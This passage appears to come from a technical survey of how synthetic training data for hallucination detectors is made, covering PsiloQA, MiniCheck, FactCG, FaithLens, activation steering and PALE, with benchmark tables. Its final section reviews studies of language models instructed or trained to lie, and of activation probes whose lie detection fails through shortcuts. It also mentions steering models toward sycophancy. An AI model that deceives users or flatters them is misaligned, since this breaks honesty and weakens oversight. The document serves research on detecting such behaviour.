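The drop in performance on unseen patterns is small on average, as the paper says, but nearly all of it comes from wrong entities. Nonsensical and irrelevant replies both break the flow of a conversation, so training on one prepares a detector for the other. This training helps less with wrong names, because they leave the flow intact. On OpenDialKG, an F1 of 0.451 means the detectors caught only about three in ten of the wrong names, assuming equal numbers of faithful and hallucinated replies and few false alarms.

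Wrong names are also hard to detect because the conversation often doesn't contain the right one. Nothing earlier in the "Yeah 3x" conversation identifies Chris Brown as the singer, so a detector needs that fact from elsewhere or has to recognize that LeBron James, a basketball player, is out of place. The instruction to use a *dissimilar* name makes this error easier to recognize than another singer's name would be.

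Mixing generators raised the OpenDialKG score from 0.451 to 0.762, even though the training data still contained no wrong names. The mixture may have trained the detectors to recognize machine-written replies in general, which would help them flag replies with wrong names without detecting the error itself.

How useful this is to a developer depends on which errors the finished application makes. Each synthetic dataset has equal numbers of the three error patterns, but the real proportions are unknown before release and could be very different. The most common error in the chatbot that Zhang and colleagues studied was a wrong or added attribute, which fits none of the three patterns. Developers can add their own patterns, but only for errors they anticipate.

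### Harder data makes a better detector

Xie and colleagues also generated data without the style features and without the error patterns, then trained and tested detectors on every combination. These are the F1 scores averaged over the three dialogue datasets.

| Test data | Trained with patterns and style | Trained without style | Trained without patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| With patterns and style | 0.938 | 0.930 | 0.856 |
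| Without style | 0.940 | 0.956 | 0.855 |
| Without patterns | 0.969 | 0.964 | 0.986 |

Without patterns, the generator's errors were easy to detect. A detector trained on them scored 0.986 on errors of the same kind but only 0.856 on the data with patterns and style. The detector trained with patterns and style scored 0.969 on the easy errors, only slightly below the other detector's 0.986. Each detector has an advantage on its own kind of data, but the advantage is very uneven, which supports the claim that harder training data produces better detectors. This is likely because crude clues are enough to identify easy errors, so a detector trained on them never has to learn subtler clues.

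The same comparison gives little evidence that the style features help. They raised F1 by less than one point on the data with patterns and style, even though this test favored the detector trained on that kind of data. On the data without patterns, which matched neither detector's training data, they raised F1 by half a point.

The transfer results are even less favourable to the full method. Across unseen generators, it averaged 0.846, compared with 0.867 for a version without style features. The simpler version also did better on unseen dialogue datasets, with an overall average of 0.889 to the full method's 0.867. The paper instead reports a lead of 0.043 for the full method, because it compares 0.867 with 0.824, the average of the simpler version's scores on wrong entities alone. If each version was tested on its own kind of data, the simpler version may have scored higher because errors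 written without style guidance were easier to detect.

Style may still matter, because the style features removed only part of the difference between hallucinated and faithful replies. They reduced the average distance that Xie and colleagues measured by 12.0% on OpenDialKG, 11.5% on ReDial and 6.8% on SalesBot. Two of the three measures in that average compare meaning, and the third compares how often different words occur. Some distance should remain, since an irrelevant reply ought to differ from a relevant one in meaning. None of the measures compares length directly, so a difference in length could have remained.

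### Hallucinated, or just machine-written?

In the data built from OpenDialKG and ReDial, as in HaluEval, people wrote every faithful reply and a language model wrote every hallucinated one, so a detector could do well just by recognising machine writing. Testing on unseen generators doesn't rule this out, because the new hallucinated replies are also machine-written and the faithful ones come from the same human conversations.

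In one of the paper's additional experiments, Xie and colleagues had a model write the error patterns instead of writing them by hand. Detectors trained on the resulting OpenDialKG data averaged between 0.978 and 1.000 on OpenDialKG, including on errors from unseen generators. They averaged only 0.667 on SalesBot for each of the five new patterns, and 0.669 on ReDial. A detector that flags everything scores 0.667 when half the samples are hallucinated. The detectors had apparently learned some feature of OpenDialKG's faithful replies and treated any reply without it as a hallucination. The feature can't have been human writing in general, since people also wrote ReDial's replies.

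The detectors trained on the hand-written patterns generalized much better, averaging 0.867 on unseen dialogue datasets. But all the test errors were synthetic too, so the scores don't measure how well the detectors would do on real errors.

Lin and colleagues' data has the same weakness, since a model edited every hallucinated sentence and people wrote the others. A simple test would be to have the generator paraphrase some faithful replies without adding errors. If a detector flagged the paraphrases, it would be reacting to the machine's style. Zhang and colleagues' method guards against this in the training data, because GPT-4 rewrites both sides of each pair.

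## Withholding evidence instead of asking for errors

Researchers can avoid some of the problems with asking models for errors by withholding evidence instead. When HaluEval's prompts asked for wrong answers, the answers came out too long, and the wrong replies that Xie and colleagues generated may have been easy to recognise as machine-written. In PsiloQA, a dataset from 2025, models answer questions without seeing the passage that contains the answer, and they often answer incorrectly. To make training data for MiniCheck, a detector from 2024, researchers kept the claim and removed its evidence from the source. Two later detectors, FactCG and FaithLens, build on MiniCheck's data. Small detectors trained in these ways have matched much larger prompted models, but the choice of what to withhold limits the kinds of error they learn from.

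### PsiloQA: one question from start to finish

In *When Models Lie, We Learn*, Rykov, Petrushina and colleagues (2025) describe how they built PsiloQA, a dataset that marks the hallucinated spans in answers in 14 languages. One of its questions is about Lillian Richter, an American lithographer.

1. GPT-4o receives a Wikipedia passage that gives Richter's dates as 1915–2000. It writes three questions of increasing difficulty, each with a reference answer. The easy one asks when Richter was born, and the reference answer is "1915".
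2. Another model answers the question without seeing the passage: "Lillian Richter was born in 1932."
3. GPT-4o compares this answer with the passage and the reference answer. It puts tags around anything that contradicts the passage or adds new information, in this case "1932".
4. Simple rules remove samples with broken or empty tags, and samples where GPT-4o changed the answer while copying it. Another model, gpt-oss-120B, then removes subjective questions, questions that make no sense without the passage, and answers in which the model declined to answer.

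The filters removed 6,575 samples. PsiloQA has 63,792 samples for training, 3,355 for validation and 2,897 for testing. About 14,000 samples, or roughly a fifth, contain no hallucination. Most of the others contain a single hallucinated span, usually fewer than five words long. Labelling with GPT-4o cost about $535, and its labels agreed fairly well with human annotators' labels.

PsiloQA has few pairs in the strict sense, but its correct and wrong answers come from the same 24 models under the same conditions. A detector therefore can't do well just by telling human writing from machine writing, as it could with HaluEval. It could still learn other shortcuts. The models range from 135 million to about 9 billion parameters, and the smallest ones make longer errors. The spans that GPT-4o marked in SmolLM2-135M's answers are more than three times as long as those in Apriel-5B's. If the smallest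 models also write more clumsily, a detector could learn to flag clumsy writing.

The labels depend on a passage that the answering model never saw. If a model had correctly added Richter's birthplace, which the passage doesn't mention, GPT-4o's instructions would have led it to mark the true statement as a hallucination. PsiloQA also filters out refusals, so detectors trained on it see almost no examples of "I don't know", which is the best answer a model can give when it doesn't know Richter's birth year.

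### How well detectors do on PsiloQA

Rykov and colleagues trained two small models on the full dataset, giving them the passage, the question and the answer. They used two scores to compare these models with methods not trained on PsiloQA. Intersection over union (IoU) is the overlap score from the ATLANTIS results. Average precision ranks every character by the detector's estimate of how likely it is to be hallucinated, then averages the precision at different levels of recall, so it needs no threshold. The table gives the English results.

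| Detector | Average precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|
| mmBERT, trained on PsiloQA | 84.9 | 70.7 |
| ModernBERT, trained on PsiloQA | 81.6 | 68.2 |
| Focus, based on the uncertainty of each word | 63.6 | 45.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, prompted with three examples | 63.2 | 40.0 |
| FActScore, using GPT-4o to check each claim | 62.4 | 25.8 |
| LettuceDetect, trained on RAGTruth | 54.2 | 43.3 |

mmBERT has only 307 million parameters, yet it had the highest IoU in 12 of the 14 languages. It had an advantage, because GPT-4o labelled both its training data and the test set. mmBERT could learn where GPT-4o tends to start and end a span, while the prompted models had at most three examples to go on.

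Focus and two other uncertainty methods had exactly the same English IoU, 45.69, although all three differed in average precision. The most likely explanation is that each method's best threshold marked either the whole answer or nothing. If so, a detector can score about 46 without locating any errors, which is higher than Qwen, FActScore and LettuceDetect scored.

Training on all the languages together usually worked better than training on one. Of the 14 languages in Mu-SHROOM, the 2025 competition that the ATLANTIS team entered, only English and Finnish did better with a detector trained on that language alone. German has the fewest samples, about 1,500. On the German part, the detector trained only on German had an IoU of 38.4, and the multilingual detector reached 64.1.

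### Transfer, compared with human labels

To compare PsiloQA with human-labelled data, Rykov and colleagues trained mmBERT on the English part of PsiloQA, on the question-answering part of RAGTruth, or on both. They then tested it on the English part of Mu-SHROOM; HalluEntity, a set of 157 biographies written by ChatGPT; and FAVA-Bench, which has 902 samples covering several types of error.

| Test set | Score | Trained on RAGTruth | Trained on PsiloQA | Trained on both |
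|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mu-SHROOM | IoU | 40.3 | 58.5 | 55.9 |
| Mu-SHROOM | Average precision | 46.5 | 70.2 | 67.3 |
| HalluEntity | IoU | 28.1 | 30.8 | 25.5 |
| HalluEntity | Average precision | 40.9 | 56.3 | 63.4 |
| FAVA-Bench | IoU | 14.5 | 14.3 | 14.9 |
| FAVA-Bench | Average precision | 18.6 | 23.1 | 17.4 |

The detector trained on PsiloQA did better than the one trained on RAGTruth in five of the six comparisons, and about equally well in the sixth. Rykov and colleagues acknowledge that the size of the training set may explain this, so the result doesn't show that GPT-4o's labels are better than human ones. PsiloQA has nearly 23,000 English samples, while the RAGTruth detector was trained on only 5,034. (The paper's breakdown by model lists only about 11,700 samples from its eight English models, but that is still more than twice as many.) Training a detector on 5,034 random samples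 from PsiloQA would have tested whether size was the reason.

The largest gain, on Mu-SHROOM, could also be due to the PsiloQA detector having been trained on errors from the same models. Rykov and colleagues chose PsiloQA's 24 models because Mu-SHROOM used them. HalluEntity is a fairer test of transfer because its text comes from ChatGPT, which isn't one of the 24. The PsiloQA detector led there by 15 points in average precision but by less than 3 in IoU.

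Adding RAGTruth to the training data further raised average precision on HalluEntity but lowered IoU. Apparently, the detector trained on both was better at ranking text by how likely it was to be wrong, but marked too much or too little of it as wrong. A different threshold might have fixed that. No version did well on FAVA-Bench.

### Errors from gaps in knowledge

Rykov and colleagues call PsiloQA's errors natural because nobody inserted them. Belikova and Rykov, who both worked on PsiloQA, later classified them as semi-natural because the researchers had withheld the passage from the models.

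The better label depends on what the detector is for. People often ask chatbots factual questions without supplying a source, so inventing a birth year from memory is an ordinary chatbot mistake. A system that retrieves documents first would have had Richter's dates in its input and would probably have copied them. It is more likely to add a detail the documents don't mention or combine two passages incorrectly. For a detector meant to check such a system, PsiloQA has too many wrong dates and names and too few errors of these kinds.

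The transfer tests don't show how much this matters, because they don't include RAGTruth's own test set, where the models did have the documents. The opposite mismatch may also be a problem. LettuceDetect was trained on answers from models that had documents, and it did poorly on answers from models that had none, although its training data was also much smaller than PsiloQA.

The models and topics narrow the data further. A larger model would know many of the facts that these small models got wrong, and its remaining errors might look different. Geography and sport each account for roughly 25–30% of the samples. Rykov and colleagues accept that some types of error may be rare in PsiloQA, since they didn't control which types the models made.

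### MiniCheck: the same claim with less evidence

*MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024) removes evidence from the document instead of withholding it from the model. If a document supports a claim only because of one sentence, removing that sentence makes the claim unsupported without changing the claim's wording. Tang and colleagues used this method to train a detector that predicts whether a document supports a single sentence.

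One of their claims, taken from Wikipedia, is that more than 5,000 people from a migrant caravan were living in the Tijuana Stadium, which could hold 3,000.

1. GPT-3.5 splits the claim into two facts: over 5,000 members of the caravan were at the stadium, and the stadium's capacity was 3,000.
2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only in combination. For the capacity, one sentence might state that the stadium used to hold 1,500 people and the other that renovations had doubled its capacity.
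3. GPT-4 writes a short news article that includes all four sentences but doesn't state the conclusions. This article supports the claim.
4. GPT-4 writes further articles, each with one of the four sentences left out.
5. The researchers pair every article with the whole claim and with each of the two facts on its own.

The table shows the labels for four of the articles.

| Left out of the article | Over 5,000 people at the stadium | Capacity of 3,000 | Whole claim |
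|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Supported | Supported | Supported |
| The doubling of the capacity | Supported | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| The old capacity of 1,500 | Supported | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| The size of the caravan | Unsupported | Supported | Unsupported |

Every column contains both labels, so the detector can't tell from a claim's length or style whether it is supported and has to read the article. The articles are also similar in length, with a median of 182 words for those that support their claims and 171 for those that don't.

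The method also produces many examples from one claim. A claim with n facts allows 2n + 1 articles (the full article and one version for each omitted sentence) and 2ⁿ − 1 combinations of facts. With two facts, that makes 5 × 3 = 15 labelled examples, 7 supported and 8 unsupported.

In practice the number is lower, because removing a sentence often leaves the claim supported. GPT-4 checked whether the remaining sentence and the claim's other facts still supported the fact in question. They did for 53% of the shortened articles, which would have been wrongly labeled as unsupportive, so Tang and colleagues discarded them. The check covers a few sentences instead of the whole article because GPT-4 makes fewer mistakes on short texts.

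Since GPT-4 wrote all these articles, Tang and colleagues made a second set of examples from about 300 real news stories. They divided each story into three parts and had GPT-4 summarise each part in one sentence. They then deleted one sentence at a time from a part and had GPT-4 judge which facts in the summary the remaining text still supported. They also paired each summary with the other two parts of its story, which sometimes repeat the same information. These labels depend more on GPT-4's judgement, because nobody planned which sentence supports which fact.

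Three of the researchers checked 40 examples from each set and agreed on the right labels. The automatic labels were correct for 80% of the examples with invented articles and 78% of those with real stories. Some errors were matters of interpretation, such as a claim about a woman who married in the village of Spean Bridge, when the article mentioned only that the couple lived there after the wedding. The researchers' own first answers were right 85% and 88% of the time on the two sets, so the task is hard for people too.

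Removing evidence mostly produces unsupported additions. It seldom produces contradictions, because a document that no longer mentions a fact usually doesn't contradict it. The detector was trained on about 14,000 examples from the two new sets and 21,000 from ANLI, a public dataset of sentence pairs that people wrote to mislead earlier models. It could learn about contradictions from the ANLI examples.

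### What MiniCheck achieved in 2024

Tang and colleagues tested their detectors on LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark they assembled from ten human-labelled datasets. They left out HaluEval because its errors were written on request. They scored each detector by balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on supported claims and its accuracy on unsupported ones, so a detector that always gives the same verdict gets 50%.

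The best version of MiniCheck, with 770 million parameters, scored 74.7%, compared with 75.3% for GPT-4 and 70.4% for AlignScore, the best earlier specialised detector. MiniCheck was trained on 35,000 examples and AlignScore on 4.7 million. Checking the 13,000 test claims cost about $107 with GPT-4 and 24 cents with MiniCheck.

Without the 14,000 new examples, MiniCheck's score fell to 59.9%. Much of that loss came from a badly placed threshold. When the researchers tuned the threshold for each dataset, the score was 75.1% with the new examples and 69.1% without them, so the gap shrank from almost 15 points to 6.

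They also compared withholding evidence with a simpler method, in which GPT-4 inserted mistakes directly into correct summaries of the news stories. A detector trained on these summaries did worse than chance on the examples with invented articles, while one trained on the stories with deleted sentences did better than all the existing detectors in the comparison. The test favoured the second detector, since its training data and the test examples were both made by removing evidence. Still, the first detector's result suggests that a detector can learn to spot inserted mistakes without learning to combine evidence from several sentences.

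### FactCG: longer chains of evidence

Lei, Li and colleagues (*FactCG*, 2025) found that MiniCheck's claims were simpler than real ones. They had GPT-4o break documents down into relations between two things, such as a company and its founder, and counted how many linked relations a reader needs to verify each claim. One was enough for 71% of the claims from MiniCheck's news stories, but for only 43–51% of the sentences in RAGTruth, depending on the task. Three or more were needed for 6% of MiniCheck's claims and 16–25% of RAGTruth's sentences. One likely reason is that MiniCheck prompts for summaries of at most 15 words, then splits many of them into smaller claims.

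FactCG's training data contains longer chains. Suppose a document states that a company built the Eiffel Tower, that Gustave Eiffel founded the company, and that Eiffel was born in Dijon. GPT-4o might write the claim "The founder of the company that built the Eiffel Tower was born in Dijon." It then removes one of the three relations from the document, such as the one about the founder. The document still mentions the tower, the company and Dijon, but it no longer connects the company to Dijon, so the claim is unsupported. A detector that only looks for matching words would probably miss this.

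Lei and colleagues also turned existing multi-step questions into claims, which gave 16,714 new examples in total. They added these to MiniCheck's data.

No language model labels the claims written from documents. A claim counts as unsupported because GPT-4o was told to remove a relation. Lei and colleagues consider this an advantage, since a detector trained on a model's verdicts may inherit its mistakes. But the label is wrong if GPT-4o removes the relation incompletely or if another part of the document implies it. MiniCheck found that evidence often survives such deletions and used a check to catch these cases.

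For claims based on HotpotQA, a further step may even have favoured wrong labels. Lei and colleagues wanted difficult examples, so they kept only those that an older inference model misclassified. If GPT-4o had failed to remove the evidence, the inference model might have correctly judged the claim supported. That verdict would have counted as a mistake, so the mislabelled example would have stayed in the data.

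The new examples raised balanced accuracy by about 3 points on LLM-AggreFact, which by then had eleven datasets. With thresholds tuned for each dataset, FactCG scored 77.2%, compared with 74.1% for a MiniCheck detector built on the same base model. The best MiniCheck model scored 75.5% and GPT-4o scored 75.9%.

Lei and colleagues also used missing evidence as a test. They took claims that people had judged supported by several sentences together, removed some of those sentences, and checked whether a detector that had accepted the claim now rejected it. FactCG rejected only 45% of the claims it had accepted, and the matching MiniCheck detector only 38%, even though both had trained on examples of this kind. Another version of FactCG reached 54%, but its scores imply that it had accepted fewer than half of the supported claims before any evidence was removed.

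### FaithLens: filtering the same data

*FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses no new documents or claims. It starts from the 52,268 examples that FactCG used, filters out many of them, and trains a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to detect hallucinations and explain its verdicts.

DeepSeek-V3.2 first generated its reasoning, a short explanation and a verdict for each of the 35,554 examples from MiniCheck's data. Three filters then determined which examples were kept.

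- **Label:** DeepSeek's verdict has to match the existing label. This removed 14,258 examples.
- **Explanation:** The explanation has to make the untrained Llama model more confident of the correct label than it was with DeepSeek's reasoning alone. This removed another 4,363.
- **Diversity:** The researchers sorted the examples into ten groups by meaning and took the most central example from each. A candidate stays only if showing it to the Llama model makes the model more confident of the correct label on at least five of these ten. This removed 5,004.

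That left 11,929 examples for the first stage of training. The second stage trained the detector on FactCG's 16,714 additional examples, which Si and colleagues didn't filter. The detector received one reward for a correct verdict and another if its explanation led an untrained Llama model to the right verdict. The second reward is an imperfect measure of the explanation's quality, because an explanation that only stated the verdict might also receive it.

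Si and colleagues tested FaithLens on a cleaned version of LLM-AggreFact, because earlier researchers had found ambiguous and mislabelled examples in the original. They added HoVer, a set of claims that require evidence from up to four Wikipedia articles. The scores are macro F1, averaged over the twelve datasets, so they can't be compared with the balanced accuracies above.

| Detector | Macro F1 |
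|---|---|
| FaithLens | 86.4 |
| GPT-5.2, prompted | 86.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning, prompted | 84.4 |
| o3, prompted | 82.1 |
| MiniCheck, newer version with 7 billion parameters | 80.7 |
| FactCG | 78.2 |
| AlignScore | 75.6 |

FaithLens's lead over GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025, is too small to mean much, but FaithLens is far cheaper to run. Checking 1,200 examples cost about 10 cents, compared with $15.30 for GPT-5.2. FaithLens also did better than DeepSeek, which wrote the explanations FaithLens learned from.

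Size explains little of the 8-point gap between FaithLens and FactCG, although FaithLens is about 18 times the size. When Si and colleagues trained the same Llama model on all 52,268 examples using only the labels, it scored 79.1, less than a point above FactCG. Explanations, filtering and the second stage of training account for the rest. Without any filtering, FaithLens scored 81.2. Removing only the label filter lowered the score to 83.5, a bigger drop than removing either of the other two filters.

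The label filter helped even though it was crude. DeepSeek disagreed with 40% of the labels, but the human check of MiniCheck's examples found only about a fifth of them wrong. If that rate held for all 35,554 examples, about 7,100 labels were wrong, and at least half of the 14,258 discarded examples were labelled correctly. Many of these were probably difficult cases that DeepSeek got wrong. Si and colleagues recognised that the label filter could leave too many easy examples, which is one reason they added the diversity filter. But that filter only chooses among the remaining examples, so it can't restore the difficult ones already discarded.

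## Using a model's internal activations to make or judge examples

PsiloQA and MiniCheck changed the text given to a model or detector, but researchers can also work with a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. Activation steering alters these numbers while the model writes, so that it makes errors without being told to. PALE judges a new answer by comparing its activations with those of answers already labelled true or false. In some tests, detectors trained on steered errors did better than those trained on prompted errors, but worse than those trained on the original labelled errors. There is also good evidence that a model told to be wrong differs internally from one that makes an ordinary mistake.

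### How activation steering works

A language model processes text in layers. After each layer it has a list of numbers for every word, called a hidden state, and the final hidden state determines the probabilities of the next word. Steering relies on the idea that a property such as unfaithfulness corresponds roughly to one direction in this space of numbers. To find the direction, researchers run the model on N pairs of bad and good texts and average the differences between their hidden states:

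v = (1/N) Σ (h_bad − h_good)

While the model writes, they replace its hidden state h with h + λv. The number λ sets the strength of the push.

Suppose hidden states had only two numbers, and there were two pairs of texts.

| Pair | Bad text | Good text | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 1) | (1, 2) | (2, −1) |
| 2 | (5, 2) | (1, 1) | (4, 1) |

The average difference is v = (3, 0). Now the model has to give Lillian Richter's birth year, which the passage gives as 1915, and its hidden state is (1, 2). In this simplified example, the first number is the model's score for "1932" and the second is its score for "1915". The probability of each answer is proportional to e raised to its score.

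- Without steering, "1932" has a 27% chance.
- With λ = 0.5, the hidden state becomes (1, 2) + 0.5 × (3, 0) = (2.5, 2), and "1932" has a 62% chance.
- With λ = 2, it becomes (7, 2), and "1932" has a 99% chance.

The average of the differences equals the difference between the two averages, so the result is the same however the good and bad texts are matched, and they don't have to be true pairs.

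### Steered errors as training data

*Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether steered outputs can train detectors. It covered four kinds of bad output: unfaithfulness to a source (using RAGTruth data), hallucination, toxicity, and sycophancy (agreeing with users whether or not they are right). The procedure for unfaithfulness was as follows:

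1. They matched 128 unfaithful answers with 128 faithful ones at random.
2. OLMo-2-7B, an open model, read each answer after an instruction to judge whether the source supported it. The researchers recorded the hidden state at the end of the text and calculated a vector v for every layer.
3. They asked OLMo to answer RAGTruth's questions and to keep to the source, while adding λv at every layer each time it wrote a word.
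4. They replaced the 681 unfaithful answers in a training set with steered ones, left its 2,735 faithful answers alone, and fine-tuned a Mistral-7B detector on the result.

The vector therefore comes from the model's activations as it reads unfaithful answers, not as it writes them, so it may not be the best direction for producing errors. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026), which covers only deliberate deception, reports that what works for detecting deception does not always work for controlling it.

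For comparison, Deshpande and colleagues trained the same detector on the original data and on errors they elicited using prompts refined over several rounds. They tried four ways of calculating the vector and seven values of λ, for a total of 28 steered runs for each kind of bad output. The table gives AUROC on real, unsteered test examples.

| Kind of bad output | Original data | Prompted errors | Best steered errors | Steered runs that beat prompting |
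|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfaithfulness | 0.768 | 0.620 | 0.697 | 19 of 28 |
| Sycophancy | 0.944 | 0.739 | 0.781 | 8 of 28 |
| Hallucination | 0.998 | 0.989 | 0.991 | 2 of 28 |
| Toxicity | 0.926 | 0.836 | 0.814 | 0 of 28 |

The best steered setting beat prompting on three of the four, but only 29 of the 112 runs did. On unfaithfulness, the best setting closed about half the gap between prompted errors and the original data. Its lead on hallucination is too small to be reliable, since the test set seems to have had only about 100 examples.

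Comparing the best of 28 steering runs with a single prompted run also makes steering look better than it is. A developer would have to choose a setting before seeing the test results. The setting with the highest validation score would still have beaten prompting on unfaithfulness (about 0.69) and sycophancy (0.77), but not on hallucination.

Differences in style may explain some of these results, as with HaluEval. OLMo wrote all the replacement errors but none of the faithful answers, so a detector could partly have learned to recognise OLMo's writing. The prompt for unfaithful answers also asked for about three sentences, while the steered answers had no such limit, so length could have contributed to steering's lead over prompting.

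Steering only partly removes the need for labelling. The method used 228 labelled unfaithful answers to replace 681, with 128 for the vector and 100 for choosing settings. Deshpande and colleagues didn't train a detector directly on those 228, so it's unclear whether steering made better use of them than direct training would have. They replaced the original errors instead of adding to them because, with the originals still in the training set, even poor steered data gave about the same score as the originals alone. Steering therefore looks most useful to a developer who has a few hundred real errors and can't get more.

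### Why stronger steering made worse detectors

A language model judge rated the steered answers as more unfaithful when λ was higher, but detectors tended to perform worse when these ratings were higher. Over the 28 unfaithfulness runs, the correlation between the rating and the detector's AUROC was −0.57, and it was also negative for the other three kinds of bad output. With the plain average-difference vector, AUROC fell from 0.693 at λ = 0.4 to 0.569 at λ = 1.

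One likely reason is that strong steering makes text incoherent. Incoherent text is easy to detect, and easily detected errors made poorer training data in Xie and colleagues' experiments.

The answers also became more alike. Deshpande and colleagues measured diversity within each answer by the variety of its words, and across the whole set by how much it could be compressed, since repetitive text compresses more. As steering got stronger, diversity across the set fell in seven of eight combinations of model and type of bad output, with correlations as low as −0.93. Diversity within individual unfaithful answers hardly changed, so each answer can look normal even when the set is repetitive. If hundreds of steered answers all claimed that the source gives no date, a detector trained on them would learn to catch little besides that mistake.

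The two-number example suggests how this could happen. At λ = 2, steering adds (6, 0) to every hidden state, which outweighs most of the differences between questions. However, the experiments don't establish the cause, and sycophancy was an exception, with OLMo-2-7B's sycophantic answers becoming more diverse as a set.

To choose a setting without training a detector for each one, the researchers propose a selection score. They rescale success (s), coherence (c) and diversity (d) to run from 0 to 1 and take the harmonic mean:

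score = 3 / (1/s + 1/c + 1/d)

One very low value pulls a harmonic mean down much more than an ordinary average. A setting with 0.9 for success, 0.9 for coherence and 0.1 for diversity has a harmonic mean of 0.25, although its ordinary average is 0.63. It would rank below a setting with 0.6 for all three, which has a harmonic mean of 0.60.

The evidence for this combined score is mixed. On the 28 main unfaithfulness runs, its correlation with AUROC was between 0.10 and 0.27, depending on the measure of diversity, which is too weak to distinguish from chance with that many runs. Coherence alone had a stronger correlation, at 0.60. But for sycophancy, coherence had a correlation of −0.69, while the combined score correlated positively with AUROC for all four kinds of bad output.

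The score worked much better in 24 further unfaithfulness runs that steered only one layer at a time, with correlations of 0.62 to 0.65. By the paper's count, 12 of these runs beat prompting, which brings the total to 41 of 136. The best of the 24 reached 0.692, about the same as steering every layer. One-layer steering was less dependable, however, since the same kind of vector beat prompting in all seven runs that applied it to every layer.

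The larger model, OLMo-2-32B, gave a worse balance of success, coherence and diversity than the 7B version in most comparisons, so all the detectors trained on steered data used the 7B model's output. Both models belong to the same family, and other families may behave differently.

### PALE: distance from true and false answers

PALE, the method in *Bolster Hallucination Detection via Prompt-Guided Data Augmentation*, uses activations to judge answers instead of to write them.

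1. Claude receives a question with its right answer and an instruction to act as a "mature hallucination generator". Under a different prompt, it receives the question alone and gives a helpful, detailed answer.
2. Another model, such as Llama, reads each question followed by one of the answers, and the researchers record its hidden state.
3. They calculate the average and the spread of the hidden states for the truthful answers, and do the same for the hallucinated ones.
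4. When Llama later answers a new question, they compare its hidden state z with both groups.

The comparison uses the Mahalanobis distance, which takes account of how widely a group spreads in each direction:

D(z) = √((z − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (z − μ))

Here μ is the group's average hidden state and C is its covariance matrix, which records the spread. PALE simplifies the calculation by keeping only the five main directions of variation. An answer's score is

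δ = D_true(z) − D_hallucinated(z)

and PALE flags the answer if δ is at least 0.15. (The paper prints the subtraction the other way round, but its explanation and its examples fit only this order.)

If a hidden state were a single number, D would be the distance from the group's average in standard deviations. Suppose the truthful answers average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the hallucinated ones average 4 with a standard deviation of 2. A new answer at 1.8 is 1.8 standard deviations from the truthful average but (4 − 1.8)/2 = 1.1 from the hallucinated average. Its score is the difference, 0.7, so PALE flags it, even though it is closer to the truthful average in absolute terms.

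The researchers tested PALE on the models' ordinary answers, and counted an answer as true if it was similar enough to the reference. The test shows whether errors that Claude wrote on request help to catch mistakes that other models make on their own. The table compares PALE's AUROC with that of the best of eleven other methods in each case.

| Questions from | Llama: PALE | Llama: best other | OPT: PALE | OPT: best other | Qwen: PALE | Qwen: best other |
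|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.732 | 0.818 | 0.742 | 0.678 | 0.837 | 0.737 |
| TriviaQA | 0.802 | 0.761 | 0.743 | 0.715 | 0.783 | 0.720 |
| CoQA | 0.579 | 0.744 | 0.786 | 0.713 | 0.790 | 0.706 |
| TyDi QA | 0.853 | 0.785 | 0.815 | 0.750 | 0.728 | 0.675 |

PALE performed best in ten of the twelve cases. On TruthfulQA, asking Llama whether its own answer was true worked better. On CoQA with Llama, six other methods beat PALE, including perplexity, which only measures how low a probability the model assigned to its own words.

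The truthful answers seem to matter more than the hallucinated ones. Using both groups improved AUROC by an average of 11.7% over using the truthful group alone, and by 39.0% over using the hallucinated group alone. This may be because answers can be wrong in many ways, so the hallucinated ones don't form a compact group.

PALE's groups could also differ in style, because only the prompt for truthful answers includes a request for detail. That prompt doesn't include the right answer, so some of the "truthful" answers may be false.

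### Told to be wrong, or simply mistaken

PALE is trained on errors that a model was told to make, but it is meant to catch errors that models make unknowingly. A model's internal state may differ between the two cases.

Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie?*, examined what happens inside Llama-3.1-8B when it is told to lie. When they told it to lie about the capital of Australia, its middle layers produced candidates such as "Sydney" and "Melbourne" before the answer began, at the formatting markers that open the model's turn. Ordinary truthful answers didn't depend on those markers in this way. They then looked for the attention heads, the parts of the model that carry information from one word to another, that contributed most to lying. On questions that Llama normally got right, switching off 12 of its 1,024 heads reduced lying to the level of its ordinary errors.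 A model told to lie therefore seems to use some components that ordinary mistakes don't need, though the experiment didn't test whether those heads also contribute to ordinary mistakes.

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations. A common way to train one is to record the activations while the model follows an honest instruction and again while it follows a deceptive one. Suppose the model lies in a share a of its responses to the honest instruction and a share b of its responses to the deceptive one. With equal numbers of responses to each, the labels "the instruction was deceptive" and "the model lied" agree on ½[(1 − a) + b] of them. If a = 4% and b = 94%, they agree on 95%, so a probe that detected only the instruction could score 95% as a lie detector. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) gives this formula and also describes a control in which probes could still tell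 the two instructions apart when the model's response made no claim that could be true or false.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, found similar problems in eight published probes. In one test, a model had to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The right answer appeared as "(13)", which breaks the formatting rule, and a wrong one as "[11]", which follows it. In other tests, the false answer was the more likely one, or agreed with the beliefs of a character the model was playing. Each of the eight probes failed at least one test, and many had learned to track obedience or likelihood instead of truth. A new probe passed all the tests after training on simple facts mixed with answers that broke instructions, so better training data can remove at least some of these shortcuts.

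A probe's performance depends even on the kind of lying. *Did you lie?* (2026) trained separate detectors for each model it studied. The detectors that read activations did better on more capable models when a prompt told the model to lie, but much worse on models trained to lie. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes trained on one of five types of truth worked on the other four, but did poorly when a model was flattering the user or when the user expected false answers. Training on all the types together largely solved this.

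PALE avoids the most obvious of these problems. It instructs Claude to write the false answers and gives Llama only the result, so Llama's activations carry no trace of the instruction. But Llama may easily recognise a false answer from Claude, and it can't as easily recognise a mistake that follows from something false it has learned. PALE may therefore work best on errors that the model could have recognised.

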